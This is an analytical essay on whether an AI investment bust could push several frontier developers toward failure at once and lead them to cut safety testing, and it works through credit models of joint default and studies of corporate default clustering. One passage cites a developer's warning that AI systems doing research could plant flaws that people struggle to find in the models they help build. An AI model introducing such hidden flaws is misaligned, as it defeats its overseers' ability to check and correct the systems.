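# Could an AI investment bust ruin several frontier developers at once, and would they cut safety to survive?

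## The two steps from an investment bust to unsafe AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They need enormous amounts of computing power. Some own their data centers, while others rent from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, or from neoclouds, smaller and usually indebted firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. *The AI bubble*, in The Week, cites a Brookings Institution projection that spending on data centers, power, chips and equipment will reach $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of American national income than electrification, the highways or the internet took. Companies are borrowing part of that money against revenue the developers have yet to earn.

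An AI investment bust would be a sharp, lasting fall in funding for AI companies and their data centers. Most discussion of such a bust concerns shareholders, lenders and economic growth, but it could also make AI less safe. A bust could push several frontier developers toward failure at the same time, and a developer close to failure might take risks with its models that it would otherwise refuse.

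### The argument as two conditional claims

The first claim is that if a bust happens, several frontier developers will come close to failure at the same time. The second is that a developer close to failure will reduce its safety effort, meaning the money and time it spends, and the revenue it gives up, to make its systems less likely to cause harm.

If developers kept up their safety work through a bust, it would be a financial event. They would shrink, merge or close, and the survivors would test their models as carefully as before. The bust might even leave more time for safety work, since a company short of money trains fewer large models. If the bust ruined only one developer, the worry would be narrower, though still real, because one badly tested system could do a lot of harm. But a healthy rival could buy the failing company or hire its safety staff, and customers could go elsewhere.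 Those options would mostly disappear if every developer ran short of cash at once.

The probabilities also multiply. Someone who puts the first claim at 40%, given a bust, and the second at 50%, given that the first is true, gets 20% for both, before accounting for how likely the bust is. The 50% has to apply to a developer whose rivals are also in trouble, an unusual situation that could either raise or lower the pressure to cut safety. A struggling company with healthy rivals has to keep up with them. If the rivals are slowing down too, the pressure may ease, or it may get worse if everyone believes that only one or two companies will survive.

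Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied the second claim for his own company. On the day its shares began trading in November 2026, he promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". A promise made on the day a company takes in about $80 billion is weak evidence of what it would do if it ran out of money. His remark also raises the possibility that having less money would weaken that resolve.

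Anthropic's legal structure ought to help. The company is a public benefit corporation, and the prospectus for its listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. The commentator thezvi is less reassured. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for safety. The duty to balance these interests also leaves directors free to give safety less weight when cash is short.

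### What it means for a company to fail

A company can "fail" in several ways, which may happen years apart or never. Its valuation falls when investors would pay less for it than before. It is illiquid when it lacks the cash to pay what is due now, and insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. It defaults when it misses a payment that a loan, lease or other contract requires. Bankruptcy is a court proceeding in which creditors either agree to new terms or divide up what is left. A bankrupt airline can keep flying during the proceeding, and a bankrupt AI developer could in principle keep training models.

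The first of these conditions can hold without the others. Suppose a developer has one billion shares trading at $400, so its market value is $400 billion. It holds $50 billion in cash, takes in $30 billion a year from customers and pays out $40 billion a year to suppliers, staff and lenders. If the share price halves, investors lose $200 billion on paper, but the company's bills don't change. As long as its customers keep paying, its cash covers the yearly gap of $10 billion for five years.

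If the same company had $5 billion in cash instead of $50 billion, it would run out in six months unless it raised more, so its share price would start to matter. To raise $10 billion, it would have to sell about 2.5% of the company at the old price and about 5% at the new one. The lower price would hurt the existing owners but not endanger the company. If nobody would buy shares at any price and nobody would lend, however, the company would be illiquid and would default on its next big bill, even if its software, chips and customer contracts were together worth more than its debts.

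So a crash in share prices hurts a developer mainly when it next needs to raise money, and a company that has just done so is hard to hurt for a while. For example, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October 2026 to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Two weeks later the company completed the largest stock market debut on record.

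Reported losses can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that convert into its own shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The bonds rose because investors valued the company more highly, and the resulting loss did not reduce its cash. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June, before the listing, by thezvi's count.

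OpenAI publishes no accounts, so information about its finances has to come from leaks. The Information reported that OpenAI held more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026), and that it would use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). On those figures, OpenAI could last into 2028 without raising more money. But the $45 billion is 80% more than OpenAI had earlier expected to spend, as Dagens PS' *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* (2026) notes, and if the new forecast is also too low, the money would run out sooner.

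### What it would take to ruin each developer

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to pay their bills and no older business to fall back on. Anthropic says it earns "substantially all of our revenue" from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and it has neither the advertising nor the cloud computing divisions that cushion Google. It owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

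Even so, either company would be ruined only if its revenue disappointed, new funding stopped, its existing cash ran out, and its suppliers refused easier terms. Some suppliers have good reason to be patient, at least while they have cash of their own. Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic as well as suppliers to it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion chip financing in which Broadcom, a chip designer, must cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and may take over the lease itself. OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic to a loss of new funding at the end of 2026. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion round after first seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation.

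Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to companies that make their money from advertising and, in Google's case, cloud services. For either to be ruined, its parent would have to collapse or stop funding it. A collapse is very unlikely, though the parents are less insulated than they were. The Week reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion the year before. The Irish Times relays a Federal Reserve warning that the largest technology firms have also used leases and guarantees to support weaker companies, so a downturn could cost them far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. Still, Alphabet could take a large loss and remain far from bankruptcy. The likelier threat to an AI unit is that its parent's board loses patience and closes it, which would not be a default.

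xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is harder to place. SpaceX sells satellite internet through Starlink, and Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, reports a theory among investors that Starlink's cash will let Musk outlast smaller rivals. Waters writes a market newsletter, and a theory about why a share price rose is thin evidence about a cash cushion. SpaceX also rents computing power to a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay its AI arm about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. Some of what protects xAI in a bust therefore depends on Anthropic staying able to pay.

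Other developers have a patron. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and several governments fund their own models. These developers fail when their patron runs out of money or loses interest, and a bust in American AI shares need not cause either. A hedge fund can make money in a crash, and a government might spend more if it sees foreign rivals falter.

This limits the first claim before any modeling starts. Losing outside money could by itself ruin two of the five best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It might also ruin xAI if SpaceX were in trouble too. DeepMind and Meta would be at risk only if something went wrong well beyond AI finance, or if their parents changed their minds about funding them. Even two failures would be worrying, since WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as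 neck and neck at the frontier. The limit also applies only to companies that might default. A research group whose parent is threatening to close it may feel much the same pressure as a company running out of cash, but it won't appear in any record of defaults.

### What cutting safety would mean in practice

A developer that lowered its safety effort would probably do it through ordinary management decisions, each of which somebody could defend. Five are worth watching for:

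- shortening the tests that a model goes through before release;
- releasing a model that has failed one of them;
- handing research to AI systems that nobody has vetted enough;
- dropping security staff;
- accepting riskier customers.

Cutting back on testing is the obvious way to save time, and the time saved is worth a lot. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, so delaying a new model by two months would reduce its main source of income. Anthropic has warned that new models may in any case arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Releasing a model after a failed test may not seem brazen to people inside the company, because whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, as Anthropic acknowledges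 in its prospectus. A company that needs the revenue can add a safeguard, decide that the test was too strict, and release the model.

Developers are already handing research to AI systems for reasons unrelated to a bust. Anthropic said in its filing that this may make its models' capabilities "advance more rapidly than" its ability to develop, validate and put in place matching safety measures. It also warned that AI systems could pass flaws on to the models they help build, and that people would struggle to find them there. A cash shortage could reduce the amount of human checking, which is slow and takes expensive staff away from other work.

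Dropping security staff would make models easier to steal, and a thief could ignore the developer's safeguards. It would also save relatively little money. Suppose a developer employs 500 safety and security people at $1 million a year each, a made-up but generous figure, for a total of $500 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, so the savings from going without all 500 people for a year would cover about nine days of that spending. If distress does lower safety effort at these companies, the larger financial gains would come from releasing models earlier and accepting customers they would otherwise turn away.

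Anthropic turned business away in early 2026 when it refused to drop its bans on the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Government contracts brought in under 2% of its revenue, although the company says the damage could spread to commercial customers. A developer that needed the Pentagon's money to meet next month's lease payment would find it much harder to refuse.

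Most of these examples come from a prospectus, in which companies list nearly anything that might go wrong so that investors can't later complain. The examples show that developers have ways to cut safety, but not whether financial trouble makes them do it.

For the first claim, models of joint default can estimate how much defaults would cluster given the links between companies, and corporate default records can show how much they have clustered in the past. Contracts and filings show which AI companies depend on which. Stress tests and the sell-off of autumn 2026 give some idea of what a fall in prices does, and the telecom bust of the early 2000s is an example of a whole industry collapsing. For the second claim, theories of risk-taking near ruin, including what economists call gambling for resurrection, can predict when desperation should make a company reckless, and studies of distressed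 firms in other industries can test whether it did. The conduct of AI developers under commercial pressure is the most direct evidence, but it has the shortest record. The law and politics of rescue bear on both claims, since a company that expects a rescue may not fail and may have little fear of failing.

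## How models of joint default work

A bank can survive a few bad loans a year but not hundreds at once, so bankers have long tried to estimate how likely their borrowers are to fail together. The models they use for this apply to AI developers too.

Credit theorists explain joint failure in three ways. The first is a common factor, a condition that moves many firms' chances of failure together. If businesses stop paying for AI models, for example, every developer loses revenue. The second is contagion, in which one firm's failure directly raises another's chance of failing. If a neocloud's main tenant fails, the neocloud may be unable to pay for its chips. The third is frailty, a common factor that nobody observes directly. Private lenders might all be losing faith in AI, and outsiders would find out only when companies defaulted faster than expected from published figures.

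Whether a government rescue would help depends partly on why the firms are failing together. Rescuing the first firm to fail may stop contagion, but it won't bring back customers who have left the whole industry.

### Five labs and one bust

Suppose that five frontier developers, or labs for short, each have a 20% chance of failing over the next few years. This figure and the others in the example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If the labs fail independently, the chance that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one fails with probability 67%. The chance that three or more fail is

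10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%,

where 10 is the number of ways to pick three labs out of five and 5 the number of ways to pick four.

Now suppose there is a 25% chance of an investment bust. Each lab has a 50% chance of failing if the bust comes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each lab's overall chance of failing is still 20%, since 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. But the chance that at least one fails drops to 55%, while the chance that three or more fail rises to 13.1%. The chance that all five fail rises from 0.03% to about 0.8%.

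So if each lab's own chance of failing stays fixed, clustering makes it less likely that at least one lab fails and more likely that many do. The average number of failures is one in both versions. In the version with a bust, failures are concentrated in the 25% of cases where the bust happens, so more of the other cases have none. If a failing lab were equally likely to act recklessly whether or not its rivals were failing, clustering would not change the expected number of reckless acts.

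Those figures apply before anyone knows whether a bust will happen. If one does, the chance that at least one lab fails is 97%, and the chance that three or more fail is 50%. Without a bust, those chances are 41% and 0.9%. The argument's first claim is about what happens in a bust, so it depends mostly on each lab's chance of failing in one. If that chance were 30% instead of 50%, three or more labs would fail in 16% of busts, and if it were 70%, they would fail in 84%.

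The example also treats the five labs as equally exposed, although Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group have rich parent companies and OpenAI and Anthropic don't. With only two exposed labs and the same inputs, correlation has a similar but much weaker effect. It raises the probability that both fail from 4% to 7% and lowers the probability that at least one fails from 36% to 33%.

### A common factor that varies by degree

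In that example, a bust either happens or doesn't, but real funding conditions can be slightly or much worse than usual. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) derives a model in which the common factor can take any value. This model has become a standard tool for bank lending.

The derivation assumes that a firm defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the debts fall due. Let Xᵢ be a score for how well firm i's assets turn out, scaled to follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm defaults if its score falls below some threshold. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a threshold. If the firm's overall chance of default is p, its threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p), which is −0.84 when p is 20%.

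Next, split the score into a shared part and a private part:

Xᵢ = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·εᵢ

Z is the common factor, such as the state of demand and credit for AI, and εᵢ is the firm's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and they are independent of each other and of every other firm's luck. ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the common factor matters and equals the correlation between any two firms' scores. The square roots keep the variance of Xᵢ at 1, since ρ + (1−ρ) = 1, so changing ρ does not change any single firm's chance of failing.

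Now fix the value of Z. Firm i fails if √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·εᵢ is less than Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the known terms to one side, it fails if εᵢ is less than (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Z)/√(1−ρ). Because εᵢ is a standard normal variable, the probability of failure given the factor is

p(Z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Z)/√(1−ρ)).

Once Z is fixed, only private luck remains, which is independent across firms. One can therefore calculate the probability of each number of failures as in the independent case, using p(Z) instead of p, and then average over all values of Z, weighting each by how likely it is.

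With p = 20% and ρ = 0.34, any two labs have a 7% chance of failing together, the same as in the example with the bust. Each lab's chance of failing is 15% when conditions are average (Z = 0), 38% when they are one standard deviation below average, and 66% when they are two below. At one standard deviation above average, it is 4%. Averaged over Z, the probability is 55% that at least one of the five labs fails, 12.4% that three or more fail, and 1.1% that all five fail. These figures are close to those from the cruder model, but the chance that all five fail is somewhat higher because Z can now take very bad values.

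A lender with thousands of similar loans can skip the last step, because the borrowers' individual luck averages out and the share that defaults is almost exactly p(Z). The worst losses are still far larger than a bell curve would suggest. In one of Vasicek's examples, borrowers each have a 1% chance of default and a correlation of 0.4, and the lender wants to keep its own chance of default at 0.1%. It needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations of the portfolio's loss, compared with 3.1 if losses followed a bell curve. The shortcut fails for five labs because one company's luck can still change the total substantially.

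### When nobody can see the factor

An analyst can look up interest rates and share prices, but not how long private lenders will stay patient or whether customers will still want AI models once they've finished experimenting. If these hidden factors affect every lab's chance of failing, the analyst has to infer them from the failures.

The five-lab example shows how this works. Suppose nobody can tell whether the bust has begun, so everyone starts by giving it a 25% chance. Then one lab fails. A given lab fails in a bust with probability 12.5% (0.25 × 50%) and fails without one with probability 7.5%, so the failure raises the chance that a bust is under way to 62.5%. The chance that any particular other lab will fail goes from 20% to 35%. If a second lab fails, a bust becomes 89% likely and the next lab's chance reaches 46%. (This ignores what people would learn from the survival of the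 others, which would pull the numbers down.)

The first failure in this story was only evidence about a condition all the labs shared, and it did not itself weaken the others. From the outside, though, it looks just like contagion. It can also cause contagion, because lenders who see one lab fail may reasonably conclude that the others are in worse shape than they had thought and refuse to refinance them.

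To look for frailty, researchers first estimate how much of the clustering in defaults observable factors can explain. Das, Duffie and colleagues tested whether such factors alone account for how closely corporate defaults bunch in time. Any clustering these factors don't explain could come from a hidden factor, from contagion, or from an observable factor the researchers left out.

### How one failure causes another

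Jarrow and Yu (2001) wrote *Counterparty Risk and the Pricing of Defaultable Securities* after crises in East Asia and the United States in which the collapse of a few firms hurt the whole economy. In their model, each firm has a default intensity, its chance of defaulting per unit of time given that it has survived so far. The intensity depends on general conditions and also changes when a counterparty defaults. For example, a neocloud that rents most of its chips to one lab might have an intensity of 0.05 a year while the lab is paying and 0.25 after the lab fails. Its chance of defaulting over the following year would then rise from about 5% to about 22%.

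This becomes awkward when firms depend on each other, because the lab's chance of failure affects the cloud company's, which then affects the lab's. Torri, Giacometti and Farina explain in *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) that Jarrow and Yu avoid this loop by sorting firms into two groups. Failures can spread from the first group to the second, but not back. This suits a neocloud with one dominant tenant better than a lab and its main cloud supplier, since either of those two could bring down the other.

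In *Infectious defaults*, Davis and Lo (2001) instead model default using only probabilities. Each firm fails on its own with probability p, and each firm that does so infects each remaining firm with probability q. If k firms fail on their own, a remaining firm escapes infection with probability (1−q)ᵏ, so it fails with probability 1 − (1−q)ᵏ. Infected firms don't infect others in this version, so contagion stops after one step.

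For five labs, take p = 10% and q = 29%, numbers chosen so that each lab's total chance of failing is once again 20%. One failure gives every other lab a 29% chance of following, and two give each of the rest about 50%. Here are the results next to those of the earlier models:

| Model | At least one fails | Three or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 67% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
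| Bust or no bust | 55% | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| Vasicek, ρ = 0.34 | 55% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| Davis and Lo, q = 29% | 41% | 18.1% | 1.5% |

Contagion produces the most mass failure in this table, but the comparison depends on cutting each lab's own chance of failure to 10% to leave room for failures spread from other labs. Someone who thinks each lab has a 20% chance of failing through its own troubles, and then learns that the labs can infect one another, should raise each lab's total chance of failure, to 37% if q stays at 29%. Unlike a change in ρ, newly discovered links between labs raise every lab's chance of failure.

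Assuming that all firms are alike also ignores many differences between them. Davis and Lo's general model allows a different infection chance for every pair of firms in each direction, but Torri and colleagues point out that this version has no simple formula and has to be simulated. Simulating five labs would be trivial, but it would require twenty infection chances, which would be hard to estimate.

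Torri and colleagues simplify in another way. In their model, a failing firm either affects no other firm or sends a shock to all of them, and each has some chance of being immune. They interpret the shock as the market's reaction to bad news. Their model seems closer to what would happen if a famous lab collapsed, since investors might pull back from all AI companies, including those that had never done business with it. A lab that had just raised several years' worth of cash would be nearly immune.

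One firm's failure can also help its competitors. Torri and colleagues mention an earlier model in which a firm's default raises the risk of default for its suppliers and customers but lowers it for its competitors. If OpenAI failed, many of its users and some of its engineers would presumably move to Anthropic or Google, and chips might become cheaper to rent. Whether Anthropic benefited overall would depend on whether the new customers arrived before its own investors lost confidence. A contagion model in which one lab's failure can only raise the others' risk leaves out these benefits, so it may overstate how many labs would fail.

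### A missed payment that travels round a loop

Infection chances don't show how money actually fails to arrive. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, start from the debts themselves. Each firm in their model owes fixed sums to others. It pays either everything it owes or, if it can't, everything it has, which consists of its outside money plus whatever the other firms pay it:

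payment by firm i = the smaller of (what i owes) and (i's outside money + what i receives)

Each firm's payment depends on the others' payments, so they all have to be worked out together. Eisenberg and Noe prove that a consistent set of payments always exists and that under mild conditions there is only one. It can be found by assuming that every firm pays in full, seeing which firms can't, reducing their payments, and repeating until the payments stop changing.

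Suppose a lab owes a cloud company $10 billion this year for computing, and the cloud company owes a chip maker $10 billion for chips. The chip maker owes its factory $6 billion and has promised to invest $4 billion in the lab. This is circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The lab also expects $7 billion from its users, and the cloud company and chip maker each have $1 billion from other sources. If everyone pays, each of the three companies has $1 billion left at the end of the year.

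Now the lab's users pay only $3 billion. Counting the chip maker's $4 billion, the lab has $7 billion and pays all of it to the cloud company. The cloud company adds its own $1 billion and pays $8 billion to the chip maker. The chip maker has $9 billion, which it divides in proportion to what it owes, so the lab gets $3.6 billion instead of $4 billion. That leaves the lab with $6.6 billion to pay the cloud company, which in turn pays the chip maker less, and payments keep falling by a smaller amount each round.

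| Billions of dollars | Owes | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 | 7.00 | 6.60 | 6.44 | 6.33 |
| Cloud company | 10 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.44 | 7.33 |
| Chip maker | 10 | 9.00 | 8.60 | 8.44 | 8.33 |

All three companies default. Together they leave $8 billion unpaid, although the lab's users held back only $4 billion, because the same loss is counted several times as it passes from one company to the next. The three companies' spare cash absorbs $3 billion of the original $4 billion, and the factory loses the remaining $1 billion.

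The loop would have broken if the chip maker had started with just $2 billion instead of $1 billion, because it could then have paid in full after the first pass. The lab and the cloud company would still have defaulted, but the lab's shortfall would have stayed at $3 billion. So a loop is most dangerous when every company in it is short of cash at once, as tends to happen in a bust. Actual contracts are more complicated, with parent guarantees, staggered dates and conditions that let one side withdraw.

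Suppose the chip maker cancels its investment. The lab can then pay only $3 billion, the cloud company passes on $4 billion, and the chip maker is left with $5 billion for its factory, just as before. Cancelling saves the chip maker nothing in this loop, because the money would have come straight back. That is a reason to expect some patience from suppliers, though a real lab would spend part of the money elsewhere.

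Two of the model's assumptions can make defaults look less likely or less damaging than they would be. The first is that a failing company hands over everything it has without paying lawyers, losing customers or selling chips at a fire-sale price. The second is that all debts fall due on the same day. Kusnetsov's thesis on bank networks extends the model to debts with several due dates and shows that using a single date can understate the danger. In the loop above, before any users leave, suppose the lab's $10 billion is due in June and the chip maker's investment arrives in December. The lab has at most $7 billion in June, so it would default without a bridging loan, even though every company in the loop could pay its debts over the full year.

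### The correlation that nobody can measure

These models take a measure of dependence as an input, such as ρ, the infection chance q or the chance of failing in a bust. Banks estimate this input from data on thousands of borrowers over many years. Frontier developers are a handful of young firms with no default history, and some don't publish accounts.

The choice of the correlation ρ makes a large difference. In the Vasicek model, if five labs each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.03% when ρ is 0, about 0.25% when it is 0.15, and 1.1% when it is 0.34. When ρ is 1, the labs always fail together, so the chance is 20%. The chance that at least three fail is less sensitive to ρ, at 5.8%, 9.0%, 12.4% and 20% for the same four values.

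Figures from other companies give only a rough guide. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, fitted the Vasicek model to 104 years of defaults among firms rated by Moody's and got correlations between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the grade of borrower. The value of 0.34 that matches the five-lab example is well above that range, but it may still be reasonable, since firms that sell similar products to similar customers and rely on the same few suppliers should be more correlated than a mix of airlines, retailers and utilities. This is an argument by analogy, though, and can't show whether the right number is 0.25 or 0.6.

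A good fit would not show what causes the clustering, either. Mori proves that the Vasicek model gives exactly the same distribution of yearly default counts as a model in which the chance of default varies from year to year, for whatever reason. That variation might come from the economy, or from contagion that yearly totals are too coarse to reveal. The two would be hard to separate even with a century of totals, and the record for AI labs is much shorter.

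Waiting for more data won't help much unless labs start to fail. The chance that all five survive the period in the example is 33% under independence and 45% in the version with a bust. Someone who had thought the two versions equally likely would, after seeing all five survive, put the version with a bust at 58%. They would also have reason to think the 20% chance of failure was too high, and a lower chance would explain the quiet period just as well as clustering does.

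## What corporate default records show about clustering

Frontier developers have no history of defaults, but other American companies have a long one. Economists have used it to test whether companies fail together only because observable conditions got worse for all of them. They agree that defaults cluster in time, but disagree about how much clustering remains after accounting for share prices, interest rates and other observable conditions.

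*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) studied 2,770 American non-financial companies between 1979 and 2004, of which 495 defaulted. It estimated each company's default intensity every month from four observable quantities: its share return over the past year, the return on the S&P 500 index, the three-month Treasury rate, and its distance to default, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a company's assets exceed its debts.

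### A clock that runs on expected defaults

A wave of defaults in a recession doesn't by itself show that anything unobserved is at work, because the estimated intensities also rise in recessions. To compare good years with bad ones, Das and colleagues rescaled time so that the expected rate is always one default per unit. Suppose there are 1,000 companies. In a good year each has an intensity of 1%, so the expected number of defaults is ten, or one every 36 days. In a bad year each has an intensity of 4%, and the model predicts one default every nine days. A unit of rescaled time therefore lasts 36 days in the good year and nine days in the bad one.

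If the estimates are right and companies fail independently given the visible conditions, defaults on this clock follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate. The number of defaults in a stretch of c units then has a mean and variance of c. A larger variance would mean that defaults cluster more than the visible conditions can explain.

| Defaults expected per stretch | Number of stretches | Variance under independence | Actual variance |
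|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.04 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.04 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.04 | 10.37 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.04 | 14.93 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.03 | 20.07 |

The variance was too high for stretches of every length, and it was double the expected value for the longest ones. An excess that large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 tries. The excess also grew with the length of the stretch, which fits a missing condition that is long-lasting and slow to take effect.

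Even so, the visible conditions explained most of the clustering. In ordinary calendar time, one test for bunching gave a result 11.5 standard deviations from what would be expected if defaults were independent. On the new clock, the gap was 3.5. Das and colleagues had to add a correlation of only 1% to 4% between companies to reproduce the remaining clustering. By comparison, they cite estimates of about 14% for companies in different sectors and 20% for companies in the same sector, before allowing for visible conditions. Conditions such as demand, share prices and the cost of credit are therefore the place to start when judging whether several labs would fail together.

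The leftover clustering could still reflect an observable condition missing from the estimates. Growth in industrial production helped predict defaults, but adding it only reduced the gap from 3.5 standard deviations to 3.25.

### A hidden factor behind the leftover clustering

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, treated the leftover clustering as frailty. They used nearly the same data, with 2,793 companies, and gave each company's intensity this form:

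intensity = exp(a + b·V + c·U + Y + Z)

V stands for market-wide conditions such as interest rates, and U for the company's own visible condition. Y is a hidden factor that changes over time and is shared by all companies, and Z is a hidden trait of the single company. The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the model to the data. Because all these terms are inside an exponential, a change in Y multiplies every company's intensity by the same amount. If Y rises by 0.7, all the intensities roughly double. Y is estimated from the timing of defaults.

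Defaults ran persistently above what visible conditions predicted from 1986 to 1991 and below it in the mid-1990s. The hidden factor changed the average default rate at least twofold between its low and its high.

Including the hidden factor mattered most for the estimated chance of very bad outcomes. Of the 1,813 companies in the sample at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted in the next five years, a period that included the telecom collapse. That total was at about the 91st percentile of the forecast from the model with the hidden factor, which is high but not extreme. A model without it would have put the chance of so many defaults at almost zero.

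Duffie and colleagues traced this to two causes of similar size: the hidden factor can get worse, and nobody knows how bad it already is. The second matters for AI even if nothing changes, because an outsider who can't tell how patient private lenders are today should give more weight both to most labs surviving and to several failing.

What counts as frailty, the hidden factor in default models, depends on which visible variables the researcher includes. In slides discussing *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty*, Gustavo Schwenkler said that frailty began mostly as a statistical artifact. He added that researchers have more recently interpreted it as a sign that investors who see distress at one company suspect it at others and become less willing to fund them.

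In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) found strong evidence of contagion among American companies, meaning that one company's default directly damages others. They rejected the hypothesis that defaults cluster only because companies share visible and hidden factors. After they accounted for both kinds of factor and for contagion, the remaining clustering was insignificant.

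### The case that visible conditions are enough

David Lando and Mads Stenbo Nielsen reached a different conclusion in a 2010 study (extended in Nielsen's 2011 *Essays on Correlation Modelling*). They followed 2,557 American industrial companies from 1982 to 2005, of which 370 defaulted, and applied the same rescaled clock. With the 2007 study's four variables, they also found excess clustering. Nearly all the evidence for it disappeared when they replaced the short-term interest rate with the gap between long-term and short-term rates, and added industrial production, each company's size, its liquid assets relative to its short-term debts, and the share of its debt due soon. For stretches with eight expected defaults, the chance of seeing so much variation if defaults were independent rose from 0.2% to 11%.

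The smaller sample can't be the whole explanation, because the old variables still failed on the new data. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* also argues, using a modified version of the 2007 tests, that defaults are independent after accounting for common conditions. Choosing variables after seeing an earlier model fail carries some risk, since a researcher who tries enough of them may find a set that passes by luck. Still, the extra variables are ones a bank would look at before making a loan.

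Lando and Nielsen also showed that the clock test can't detect one kind of contagion. They simulated 1,000 companies with good credit ratings and 1,000 with poor ones over 24 years. Each time a poorly rated company defaulted, 1% of the well-rated companies immediately dropped to the poor rating, where defaults were ten times as likely. None of the tests detected this contagion. The clock test takes each company's rating as given, so it doesn't show whether another company's failure caused a downgrade. Similarly, if one lab's failure made the share prices of the others crash, the test would count the low prices as part of the general conditions.

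In the real data, other companies moved slightly closer to default after months with many defaults, as measured by their share prices and debts. One extra default raised the average company's default intensity by about 0.24%, and a typical year's 15 defaults raised it by about 3.7%. But an average over more than 1,000 mostly unconnected companies can hide a large effect on a few. If a failure affected only one company in a hundred, an average rise of 0.24% would mean a rise of 24% for each company affected.

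Written explanations of defaults give contagion less support. Nielsen reports that he and Lando read all those in the database of Moody's, the rating agency, and hardly any mentioned the failure of an outside company. Heartland Wireless, a Texan television company, is typical. It expanded on borrowed money, and its revenue rose from $2.2 million in 1994 to $78.8 million in 1997, but it lost $134.6 million in 1997 and missed an interest payment in April 1998. Moody's attributes the default to heavy debts, limited technology and competition from cable companies. These explanations may well leave out indirect causes, such as a lender who became nervous after another borrower failed.

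A famous exception shows that the amount of clustering measured depends on what counts as a separate company. When the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in June 1970, it stopped paying other railroads for the use of their cars, while they still had to pay it. The Lehigh Valley Railroad, which was mostly owned by Penn Central, went bankrupt three days later. An earlier version of Azizpour and Giesecke's contagion model included 24 simultaneous railroad defaults, 22 of them from the Penn Central group. Lando and Nielsen left out repeat defaults within a corporate family, and they think this may be one reason they found less contagion. The same problem could arise in AI if a lab failed along with several separate companies that had borrowed to build its data centers. A simple count would show a cluster of defaults even though only one business had failed.

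Whichever side of this dispute is right, an AI bust could ruin several labs at once. Even if visible conditions explain nearly all the clustering, a bust could worsen those conditions for every lab. The dispute matters more for whether saving the first lab would protect the others.

### The railroad defaults of the 1870s

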